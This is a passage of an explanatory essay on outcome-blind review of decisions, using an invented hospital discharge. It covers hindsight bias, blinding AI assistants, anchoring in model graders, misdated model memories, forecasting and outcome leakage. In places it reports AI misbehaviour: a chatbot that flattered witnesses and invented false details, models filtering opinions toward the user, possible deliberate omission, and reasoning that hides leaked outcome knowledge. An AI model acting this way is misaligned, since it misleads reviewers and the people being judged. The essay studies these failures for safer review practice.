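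A reviewer may have a good reason to change her verdict, and the record should let others see whether she had one. *Taking Race Out of Criminal Charges* (Route Fifty, 2021) gives examples of legitimate reasons for California's prosecutors to change a charging decision, including a suspect whose appearance matches security footage and a name that leads to a record of similar offences. In an outcome-blind review, a contradiction between the doctor's later statement and the tool's log would be a legitimate reason, but the case now seeming more serious would not.

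The changes recorded across many reviews can also be used to measure outcome bias. If reviewers often lower their marks without citing a new fact after learning of a bad result, but seldom do so after learning of a good one, the outcome is probably driving the changes. An assistant could sort the written reasons, although a person should check a sample. The hospital would have to include cases that ended well for comparison.

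Reviewers may also find blinding useful because it makes them more convincing. The College holds that presenting images blind strengthens an expert's credibility. Robinson and Mehta cite an experiment in which mock jurors found blinded experts significantly more credible. Canadian Lawyer's *When radiologists get it wrong*, which features a law firm that represents injured patients, recommends that experts read the images before receiving the clinical history, to weaken any accusation of hindsight bias. But lawyers value a credible witness whether or not the opinion is right, and a single hired expert's first reading is still influenced by who hired them.

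### The assistant needs blinding too

Suppose the reviewer in the invented case has read only the redacted file but consults an assistant that has the full one. Its answers can let the heart attack influence her judgment, even if she tells it not to mention the result. She might also tell it to ignore the result, or to answer as if it did not know the result.

Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 scenarios that ask for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 versions. They also wrote versions that left out race and gender, so for each scenario they could measure how much a model's answer differed from the one it gave without that information.

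They measured the distance in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of a yes. A shift of 1.34 logits multiplies the odds by about 3.8, which raises a 50% chance of a yes to 79%. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both much weaker than today's best models.

| What the model received | Qwen: average distance from its blind answer | GPT-4.1: average distance from its blind answer |
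|---|---|---|
| The scenario with race and gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An added instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An added instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full scenario, then a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking the model to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. The instructions did somewhat reduce one group's average advantage over another. But they also changed how readily the models said yes to anyone, so comparing only group averages would have missed most of the shift away from the blind answers.

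Giving a redacted scenario to a fresh copy of the model worked. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer when the researchers showed it to them. Their final answers were closer to the blind ones than when they had no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. A reviewer who has heard about the heart attack can't make herself forget it, but she can open a new conversation, supply only the redacted file and ask the assistant for its opinion. Redaction only removes information from the file, though, and a model may have learned about a famous case in training.

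The models did not reliably blind themselves. When told to ignore race and gender and given a tool for querying a fresh copy of themselves, Qwen used the tool in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in only 24%. When they did use it, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its queries and Qwen in more than three quarters. A hospital should therefore have separate software do the redaction and start the fresh copy, instead of trusting the assistant to do both.

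The reviewer should also see the fresh copy's answer directly. In another experiment, Christian and Mazor asked the models to take sides in 60 disputes involving the user, such as a quarrel between roommates. GPT-4.1 accepted the blind copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. An assistant that knows how the case ended or what the reviewer hopes to hear could filter a blind opinion in a similar way.

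Christian and Mazor tested race, gender and the user's side in a dispute, but not outcomes, so their results are only indirect evidence about reviews of past decisions. The comparison is reasonable because an outcome is also information that the model has and should set aside for the first judgment. But an outcome, unlike race, can bear on the quality of a decision, so models might treat it differently.

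### Earlier verdicts in the file

The outcome can also reach an assistant through somebody else's opinion. A hospital file may contain a senior doctor's criticism or an earlier reviewer's mark, and both people may have known about the heart attack. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how earlier marks affect language models that grade written answers. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the researchers also gave them an attempt number and a previous score drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

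Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw this information. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's grades fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's grades fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. In a closer analysis of GPT-4.1 on one text, the drop was about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This suggests that the presence of a failing mark mattered more than its value, although the attempt number may have contributed.

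An earlier wrong verdict also made errors harder to correct. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 222 messages that another model had misclassified under a company's compliance rules. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. Telling the model to disregard the earlier information removed the loss of accuracy on a second set of messages, which the other model had classified correctly, but did not reduce the drop in grades on the one text where the researchers tried it. They conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave the earlier score out. For an outcome-blind review, the assistant's file should therefore contain neither the result nor anyone's later opinion of the decision. If a second reviewer also uses an assistant, it should not see the first reviewer's mark.

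### Direct tests of these biases in models

At least one study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), has tested language models for hindsight bias directly. It covered 30 biases in 20 models and found each bias in at least some of them. The hindsight test compares a model's estimates with and without the true value, and counts a shift towards that value as bias. This resembles the general-knowledge questions in some experiments on people, but is quite different from judging from a patient's notes how foreseeable a heart attack was. The models are also now two years old.

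No published experiment seems to change only the result of a decision and measure how a language model rates the decision itself. The closest is the simulated survey by Toubia and colleagues, which tested how well a model imitates people.

A hospital can test an assistant itself instead of waiting for such a study. It can take a few dozen redacted files, add a good ending, a bad ending or no ending to each, and ask a fresh copy of the assistant to rate the decision in each version. The files have to be new to the model, which rules out the bypass story. Each version should run several times, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The difference between the ratings for good and bad endings is the assistant's outcome gap on the hospital's own kind of case. Comparing both with the ratings for no ending shows whether the assistant marks decisions up after good results,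 down after bad ones, or both.

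## Reconstructing what was known at the time

Hiding the heart attack keeps it out of the reviewer's first judgment, but she still has to find out what the doctor knew when he sent the patient home. A hospital file makes this hard because it groups documents by type and includes some that existed that night but never reached him. A reviewer who reads the whole file therefore knows more than he did, even if nobody has told her about the heart attack.

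Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, warns that investigators easily become "retrospective outsiders". They look back on events that seem to lead to one inevitable result and point out where people went wrong. He thinks this explains little and may not prevent the next accident. He proposes instead that investigators reconstruct the situation people faced.

### A dated record of the evidence

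To do that, the reviewer needs a list of every item of evidence, showing when it came into existence and when it reached the decision-maker. She also needs the source of each time, so that someone can check it, and she needs to know what else he was dealing with. Here is an extract for the invented case, whose details are also invented. Times are in hours and minutes after the man's arrival.

| Item | Came into existence | Reached the doctor | What else he was dealing with |
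|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracing with the tool's flag | 0:12 | 0:40, when he opened it | Eleven other patients in his care |
| Normal blood test | 1:35 | 2:10, when he opened it | A resuscitation in the next bay until 2:05 |
| Override of the flag | 2:14 | His own action | A nurse's question about another patient at 2:13 |
| Discharge (decision time) | 2:20 | His own action | Two new ambulance patients at 2:16 |
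| Older heart tracing from another hospital | Two years earlier | Never; it arrived at 9:05 | Not applicable |
| Nurse's note that the man looked grey | Three days after the discharge | Never as a note; whether she told him that night is not known | Not known |

The older tracing existed long before the man arrived but could not have influenced the discharge, though a reviewer may still ask whether the doctor should have requested it. The nurse's late note stays out of the first reviewer's file. The record must allow "not known" as an entry. Otherwise, whoever compiles it will guess, and someone who knows the outcome will probably make guesses that fit it. Recorded times also have limits, because a computer log can show that the doctor opened a result but not that he took it in.

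Exact times matter more than the order of events. In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, a handbook for investigators, Dekker argues that workload, fatigue and distraction are almost meaningless without time. A list of events in order would show that the override followed the nurse's question, but not that they were one minute apart. NHS England tells investigators that their narrative need not be chronological, because people often work from activity to activity. The record needs exact times to show what overlapped, but the written account can be organised by activity.

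### Showing the reviewer the earlier viewpoint

Even a detailed record doesn't show the situation as the doctor saw it. Experiments at Caltech suggest that it helps to let the reviewer see what the decision-maker saw. In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (2012), Wu, Shimojo and colleagues asked 97 students whether blurred photographs contained a person. Other students, the evaluators, estimated what share of the first group had said yes to each photograph.

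Evaluators who saw the clear photograph first gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher for photographs with a person than for photographs without one, when both had drawn the same share of yes answers. The gap was 18 points for evaluators who learned the answer only in words, and 8 points for those who did not know it. When the reviewer in the invented case finally learns about the heart attack, a line of text may therefore bias them less than a scan of the damaged heart.

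The researchers then tracked people's eyes. Hindsight bias was larger for photographs that the evaluators and the original viewers had looked at differently, but only when the photograph contained a person. To test a remedy based on this finding, the researchers ran a third experiment in which 34 evaluators judged half of the photographs as before and the other half with moving dots showing where the original viewers had looked.

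For photographs with a person, the average bias fell from 6.7 to 3.2 percentage points. But it also fell, from 7.9 to 6.3 points, among 37 evaluators who never saw the dots, and the difference between the two reductions was not significant. Estimates became significantly more accurate with the dots, but not in the control group. Wu and colleagues suspect that some people in the control group noticed what the experiment was about and shifted all their estimates, which would make some more accurate and others less. The dots may have helped evaluators see which photographs had really been hard. Caltech's article for the public, *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias*, presents the technique as a way to reduce the bias, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it reduces bias.

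None of the three experiments tested a warning about hindsight bias. Colin Camerer, one of the researchers, says in the Caltech article that merely telling people about the bias does not work, but this conclusion comes from earlier studies, including Fischhoff's. Guilbault and colleagues' pooled analysis also found no significant effect from methods meant to reduce the bias. The radiologists in the blurred-nodule experiment may be an exception.

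In a hospital, the equivalent of the dots might be a replay of the doctor's screens in the order he opened them, including the alerts about other patients. Camerer's team suggests recording how doctors look at scans, for the same reason. It is uncertain whether this would work for written files, because Wu and colleagues tested only blurred photographs. They also did not compare the dots with a written description of where people had looked, so it is an inference that showing works better than describing.

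### What an assistant can add and what it can leave out

Compiling the record by hand is slow because evidence about the doctor's workload is spread over other patients' files, phone logs and the tool's own log. An assistant can read thousands of entries, extract their times and link each test result to when the doctor opened it. It can also list contradictions, such as a note timed at 2:00 that mentions a blood test result he first opened at 2:10. NHS England already gives investigators a template for logging the information they gather, so an assistant could fill in a form that hospitals know.

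A reviewer's knowledge of the outcome can influence how she words a request to the assistant, and therefore what it shows her. Suppose the doctor in the invented case opened 64 items before the discharge, of which nine concerned this man and three suggested heart trouble. If the reviewer asks for signs of heart trouble, she sees only those three, whereas the doctor saw them scattered among 61 others. She should instead ask for everything he opened or heard between the man's arrival and the discharge, whichever patient it concerned.

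Summaries also tend to omit possibilities that were considered and rejected. The doctor may have spent twenty minutes ruling out a blood clot in the lung. A summary built around the heart attack would probably leave this out, although it accounts for some of his time and shows that he was considering dangerous causes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes a similar problem at shift changes, where an AI summary can make the working diagnosis look settled by dropping the doctor's doubts and the alternatives he had set aside but not ruled out.

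Ordinary software can catch some of these gaps by checking that every log entry from the relevant period appears either in the record or in a list of exclusions with reasons. It can also check that every quotation in the record appears word for word in the file. These checks guard against accidental errors, but deliberate omission by an assistant is a harder problem.

### Dates from the model's memory

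An assistant can also supply facts from its training, but the dates of those facts are much less reliable. A reviewer might ask which treatment guideline was in force on the night of the discharge, and the assistant might mix two editions in its answer.

In *Total Recall?*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Board, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well a model separates what people knew on a given date from what they learned later. Economic statistics suit this test because agencies publish a first figure on a known day and often revise it. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, without internet search or reference documents.

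Researchers asked an AI model for past growth rates of the American economy, either as first published or after all revisions. When they asked for the first figure, the answers were best described as a blend of about two thirds first figure and one third revised figure. When they asked for the revised figure, the blend was about 60% revised and 40% first. The researchers also told the model to use no data from after the quarter in question. In some of their analyses, its errors were still related to surprises in the following quarter's growth, but they call this evidence preliminary.

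The model also made mistakes about when information had become public. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, the researchers told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. that day and asked for the latest available month of 13 economic series. They asked each question ten times. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one series named a month whose figures had not yet been published. In early January 2015, for example, the model was confident that the December unemployment figures were out, although the agency published them unusually late, on 9 January.

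Such days were rare in any single series, at just under 7% for consumer prices and less for the others. The overall figure is high because the errors fell on different days. If errors were independent, an average of 1.7% per series would produce it (1 − 0.983¹³ ≈ 20%). By the same arithmetic, if an assistant misdates 1% of hospital record entries at random, a record with 200 entries will contain two wrong dates on average, and the chance of at least one is 87%. A person therefore needs to check the dates that the verdict depends on.

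Better instructions did not solve the problem. The model often gave an outdated month out of caution, so the researchers told it to name a newer release whenever it was at least 51% sure. This instruction made its answers about construction spending more accurate. For consumer prices, the instruction almost eliminated outdated answers but produced more premature ones, and accuracy fell. The model's estimates of the statistics themselves were also less accurate for the final year before its knowledge cutoff, with errors roughly doubling for most series. This is a drawback for reviews, which often concern recent events.

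Crane and colleagues tested a model far weaker than today's best. They did not give it documents to consult, though they think doing so might reduce some of the errors. But their explanation for the errors, that training text often lacks a clear date, also applies to newer models. An assistant should therefore take every date from a document and leave the entry blank if no document gives one. If the reviewer needs a guideline, someone should give the assistant the archived edition from the time of the decision.

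Hospitals also revise their reports. A junior radiologist may report a scan overnight, and a senior colleague may correct the report in the morning. The record should contain both versions with their times, because a doctor who made a decision at 3 a.m. had only the first.

### Interviews after the event

Some facts exist only in people's memories, such as whether the nurse mentioned the man's colour to the doctor. By the time anyone asks, both have heard about the heart attack, and their memories may have changed. Questioning can distort those memories further, which matters if a hospital wants an assistant to interview many staff quickly.

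Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. All but a control group then answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers had dropped off their car, although the robbers had come on foot. The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot that only read them out, or a chatbot that used a language model to respond to people's answers. Everyone then took a memory test, and took it again a week later.

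| Group | False memories on the five misleading points, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that responded to answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The chatbot with fixed questions did not do significantly more harm than the survey. The chatbot that responded to people's answers did, because the researchers had instructed it to agree with them and reinforce what they said. When someone accepted the false detail about a car, it praised the answer and invented more details. The experiment therefore shows how much harm an agreeable interviewer can do, but it doesn't test an ordinary one. Within a week, the gap between the responsive chatbot's group and the control group shrank from 26 to 16 points, because people who had no interview developed false memories on their own.

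Talking with a chatbot can distort memory outside formal interviews too. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read a misleading summary of it, and others discussed it with a misleading chatbot. The chatbot produced significantly more false recollection than the summary. A doctor should therefore give his own account before he reads an AI assistant's summary of the case or discusses the case with an assistant. If the hospital replays his screens to him, it should show the originals rather than AI-made re-enactments, because MIT Media Lab, where several of these researchers work, lists manipulated images among the ways AI can distort memory.

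Other experiments show that a chatbot can also help people remember events. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested 90 adults who had witnessed a staged event. Ten minutes afterwards, a third of them answered brief questions from a chatbot, a third answered questions from a person, and a third gave no account. A week later, a person interviewed all of them in depth. Out of a possible 111 correct details, the chatbot group recalled 56.7 on average, the group first questioned by a person recalled 52.5, and the group that gave no early account recalled 38.2. The first two groups were also more accurate than the third, and did not differ significantly from each other.

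A hospital can rarely match that timing. In the invented case, nobody knew the discharge would matter until two days later, when the doctor had already treated many other patients. To get the benefit, the hospital would have to collect brief accounts routinely, before knowing which it would need.

The quality of the questions matters more than who asks them. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 78 children aged six to eight watch a video and answer questions. For about half of them, ChatGPT wrote the questions and a researcher presented them. Untrained people interviewed the rest. Children gave less false information in response to ChatGPT's questions, but only because it asked fewer. The amount per question was about the same, as was the proportion of questions of the type experts recommend.

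Two recent interviewing systems have useful safeguards. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), researchers choose the main questions and the AI may only add follow-ups. *SparkMe* (2026) includes a test that counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains an assumption or evaluates the person's answer. "Did you notice how grey he looked?" fails because it assumes that he looked grey, while "What do you remember about how he looked?" passes. The chatbot that praised people's answers would also have failed. A hospital could choose the main questions itself and have a separate model apply this test to every follow-up before the doctor sees it.

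### Records made at decision time

This reconstruction would be less necessary if doctors recorded their reasoning before the outcome was known. Wu and colleagues cite a small 1987 experiment by Davies in which people showed less hindsight bias when they could reread the thoughts they had written before making their original judgments. The experiment is closer to a hospital review than the blurred photographs are, but its participants were recalling their own judgments, not assessing someone else's.

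A record made at the time can also show which ideas came from an AI tool. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember what they created with or without AI. In the invented case, the doctor might sincerely remember noticing the oddity in the heart tracing himself, even though the tool had flagged it. The record would not settle how much weight he should have given the flag.

Greengrass proposes a fuller record in a framework called BRACE (Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement). A diagnostic assistant built this way would invite the doctor to enter possible diagnoses and his confidence in the leading one before showing its own list. It would record which diagnoses remained open, which he had put aside and why, which tests were pending, and what should make him reconsider.

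In an example Greengrass invented, a patient with chest pain has a scan that rules out a blood clot in the lung and goes home with a diagnosis of muscular pain. The patient returns 38 hours later with worse symptoms, after two changes of staff. The new doctor can see from the saved record that her colleague had set aside inflammation around the heart without ruling it out. She examines the patient again and finds the inflammation. A week later, the first doctor may review the record privately and voluntarily.

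That review is for learning. It is not outcome-blind, because it includes the final diagnosis along with the earlier reasoning. Greengrass says managers, disciplinary bodies and anyone assessing competence must not use the record, even after a patient safety incident. He argues that doctors who expect others to judge them by their doubts will stop writing them down, and the record will lose its value for learning.

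The argument is plausible, but under the rule investigators would have to fall back on notes and memories, and a doctor who had reasoned well would lose his best evidence. Hospitals could let doctors release their own records, but then investigators might treat a refusal as an admission. Greengrass himself doubts that hospitals can keep the records separate, because institutions often find new uses for data they already hold.

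Nobody has tested BRACE as a whole. Greengrass calls it a conceptual framework and bases much of it on research into memory, learning and automation in other settings. For each element he lists a way to measure success and notes whether the measure is new:

| Element of the proposal | What researchers would measure | Status of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to verify a diagnosis | How often doctors accept wrong AI advice or miss problems that the AI did not flag | Already in use elsewhere |
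| Prompts about missing evidence | Whether confidence follows the evidence as it arrives | Partly in use |
| Saved reasoning | Whether open possibilities survive interruptions and changes of staff | Partly in use |
| Prompts about overlooked findings | The share of relevant findings that the doctor considered | New |
| Barrier against use in appraisals | Whether the barrier holds under real employment conditions | New |

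Having a measure for an element does not show that the element works. These measures also would not show whether a later reviewer judges the doctor more fairly, because the framework was built to protect doctors' skills.

Hospitals that want evidence for accountability could try a separate log, much shorter than the private record, and tell doctors in advance that investigators might read it. In the invented case, the doctor could write three lines at discharge, giving his estimate of the risk, his reason for overriding the flag and what would have changed his mind. He might write defensively, but he could not tailor the entry to a heart attack that had not happened yet. The entries would take time to write, and about 98 in every 100 would concern patients who had no heart attack, but those could still serve as comparison cases in outcome-blind reviews.

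## Estimating how foreseeable the outcome was

Few doctors write down a risk estimate when they send a patient home, so the reviewer usually has to work one out afterwards. She can start with how often the outcome occurred in similar cases, then adjust for the evidence the doctor had at the time. She can't rely on her impression that the doctor should have foreseen the outcome, because hindsight bias distorts that impression.

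### From a base rate to a probability

The count gives her a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in cases of the same kind. In the invented case, 2% of patients like this man have a heart attack after going home. That figure reflects his chest pain and normal blood test, but not the flag on his heart tracing.

Suppose the tool flags 60% of the patients who go on to have a heart attack and 10% of those who don't. Of 1,000 patients like this man, 20 will have a heart attack, and the tool flags 12 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 who stay well. A heart attack therefore follows only 12 of its 110 alerts. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

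P(heart attack | flag) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.012 / 0.110 ≈ 11%

The alert raised the man's estimated chance of a heart attack more than fivefold, but about eight in nine flagged patients don't have one. The 60% is the share of heart attacks the tool catches, though it is easy to mistake for the man's own risk. After the heart attack, the reviewer was convinced she would have put his chance at one in five, which is nearly double the one-in-nine risk among flagged patients.

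The foresight probability was 2% or 11%, depending on what a competent doctor could have known that night. If the hospital had told its staff the tool's error rates, the doctor could have worked out the 11% figure. If nobody had told them, he knew only that the tool sometimes raises false alarms, so an estimate not far above 2% was reasonable. In that case, the hospital deserves the criticism.

What the doctor saw when he looked at the tracing himself is also evidence. Suppose competent doctors find something wrong on half of the flagged tracings that precede a heart attack and on a fifth of the false alarms. Among the flagged patients whose tracings look normal to the doctor, 6 will then have a heart attack and about 78 won't, so the chance falls from 11% to 7%. If he dismissed the flag without looking, it stays at 11%.

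Reviewers can't judge the decision from either number alone. Whether 7% is low enough to send a man home depends on the harm of missing a heart attack and the burden of a second blood test. A hospital should set the threshold for acceptable risk before the review, because a reviewer who sets it after learning the result will tend to choose one the doctor failed to meet.

The estimate also depends on the comparison group. The man belongs to several groups with different rates, such as everyone with chest pain, men in their fifties, and patients with a normal first test. A narrow group resembles him more closely but contains fewer people. If the hospital has seen only 50 such patients, a rate of 2% means a single heart attack. An assistant can calculate the rate for several groups and show how much it varies. Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company,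 considers this kind of analysis the main strength of AI forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that people often use judgment where the analysis would take too long, while an AI can ground nearly every part of a forecast in explicit base rates.

How often the tool's alerts are right also depends on the group of patients. On a ward where 10% of patients go on to have a heart attack, the same tool, which flags 60% of those patients and 10% of the others, would be right in 40% of its alerts. An assistant that copies the share of correct alerts from the manufacturer's brochure could therefore be far off. The assistant needs the two flagging rates, the local base rate, and records from before the decision.

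### How jurors judge an overridden alert

People who judge a doctor rarely do this arithmetic. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues ran two experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors judging a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In the earlier experiment, published in 2025, 652 people read about a brain bleed and 682 about a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Each person read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. The table shows the share who decided he had not.

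| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

For the brain bleed, the radiologist fared about 17 percentage points worse with jurors when he overrode a correct alert than when he had no AI. When jurors were told that half of the alerts were false, the figure was 48.8%, which did not differ significantly from the 56.3% without AI. For the cancer, this disclosure helped him much less. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen the two illnesses and their consequences as different in severity.

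Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Once they know it makes mistakes, they are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. The numbers fit that explanation, but they don't show that the jurors reasoned well with the error rates. If half of all alerts are right, the radiologist faced an even chance of a bleed, far more than the 11% in the invented case. That alarming figure still made the jurors more lenient, presumably because those who heard no figure took the alert as close to certain.

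The 1% is harder to interpret, because whether it is impressive depends on the base rate. If only 1% of scans show a bleed, a tool that never flags anything will also be wrong in 1% of its all-clears. A juror who doesn't know this might take the 1% as a sign of an excellent tool and conclude that anything it misses must be nearly invisible. In the invented case, 8 of the 890 patients without a flag have a heart attack, or 0.9%, while the rate for a useless tool would be 2%.

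The later experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied the radiologist's routine. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient received a drug that worsened the bleeding and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it both before and after seeing the result. A breach of duty was found by 106 of 142 participants (75%) when he read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when he read it twice.

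The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist without AI, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) also points out. The penalty for overriding the alert nearly disappeared, although the scan, the alert, the wrong answer and the injury were identical. Some of the leniency is reasonable, because a radiologist who reads a scan twice has two chances to spot the bleed and does the first reading without the AI. The experiment can't show whether the jurors cared about the number of readings or about the independent first reading, and it didn't include a case in which the AI also missed the bleed.

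The results show how much a correct alert adds to the blame once people know it was correct. They don't measure outcome bias, because every participant in both experiments knew that the patient had come to harm. Participants also answered individually online, whereas a real jury hears opposing lawyers and experts.

If radiologists expect this treatment, they have a reason to go along with the AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. In the invented case, a doctor who never overrode the tool would keep 98 healthy people in hospital for every 12 who went on to have a heart attack.

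A reviewer who knows about the heart attack can make the same error as the jurors. An assistant can state next to the alert that of 1,000 such patients, 20 have a heart attack, and that the tool flags 12 of those 20 and 98 of the others. This wording doesn't imply that the doctor was right or wrong. It also includes the base rate, whereas each juror received at most one error rate.

### Asking an AI forecaster for the probability

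Counting past outcomes works when a hospital has seen thousands of similar patients. Many reviews concern events that lack a long record of similar cases, such as a bank's collapse or a failed merger. For these, the reviewer might ask an AI to forecast how likely the event was, using only what was known beforehand.

AI has become good at forecasting. ForecastBench is a public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions taken from prediction markets, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters'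 median forecast. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate statistically from them.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company whose superforecasters work for paying clients, emphasizes this caveat. It argues that the human baseline is a snapshot from July 2024 of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The company also complains that models can copy market prices, because ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for market questions. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

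The objection about the baseline is now much weaker. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places, but as a group they now perform roughly as well as the best AI systems.

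The objection about copying matters more for reviews. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market price they had been given. A good score on such questions may partly reflect the skill of the traders who set the price. Nobody trades on whether a particular patient will have a heart attack, so an AI reviewing the decision to discharge that patient would have to estimate the risk without a market price.

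The reviewer's question is also harder than most contest questions because it is conditional: she wants to know how likely a heart attack was if the man went home. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, and were preparing a new test. For the hospital case, the count of similar patients remains a better source than an AI forecaster, which is most useful where no count exists.

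### Models that already know how the story ended

In forecasting contests, the AI answers before the event, but a reviewer asks afterwards, when the model's training text may already include the outcome. If she asks how foreseeable a famous bank failure was, the model may give a high probability because the warning signs were strong, or because its training text included reports of the failure.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that it is impossible to tell from a model's answers alone whether it predicted an outcome through skill or recalled it from training. The reviewer wants the answer the same model would give if it had been trained only on text from before the decision. That version usually doesn't exist, so she gets an answer from a model that was also trained on later text. A confident correct answer could come from skill or recall. A hesitant answer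 is also ambiguous, because the model might be imitating a poorer forecaster.

The effect is clear in economic data. The researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training text ended in October 2023, to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether the American economy would grow by more than 2.5% in a given quarter, which happens about half the time. The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters up to its training cutoff, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after the cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only a handful of quarters, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

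Information about the outcome affects how a model interprets text as well as the probabilities it gives. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained only on text up to that year might class the article's tone as optimistic, while one whose training data covers the 2008 crash might class it as negative. Outcome information can also affect an assistant's answer when a reviewer asks which warnings in a file were important, though she might not think of that question as a forecast.

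*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of an instruction to forget. The researchers gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 had resolved before every model's training cutoff, so each model could have seen the answers. The rest had resolved after all the cutoffs. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and scored their forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

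If the instruction had worked fully, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap. The share ranged from 91% for business questions to 33% for politics and geopolitics, probably because the training text covers elections and wars far more than company figures. For the same reason, the instruction would probably close only a small share of the gap in a review of a famous disaster.

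Asking the models to reason step by step changed little, except that it made the leak harder to spot. The researchers searched the written reasoning for facts that nobody could have known at the pretended date and found none in over 98% of it, although the forecasts still benefited from the answers. Models trained specifically to reason included such facts slightly less often but had a larger gap (0.086 on the Brier score, against 0.064 for the others). A reviewer who finds no mention of the heart attack or the bank's failure in an assistant's explanation therefore learns very little about whether the outcome influenced the estimate.

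The two sets contained different questions, and the later ones might have been harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions that resolved at the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training text from that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, which did not, scored 0.204. These are roughly the scores a model would get by always giving what happened a probability of 63% and 55%, respectively. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have read about. This is only one pair of models, but the gap is hard to explain by the questions' difficulty. Fischhoff's students, who had to answer as if they had never heard the outcome, raised their estimates by a similar amount.

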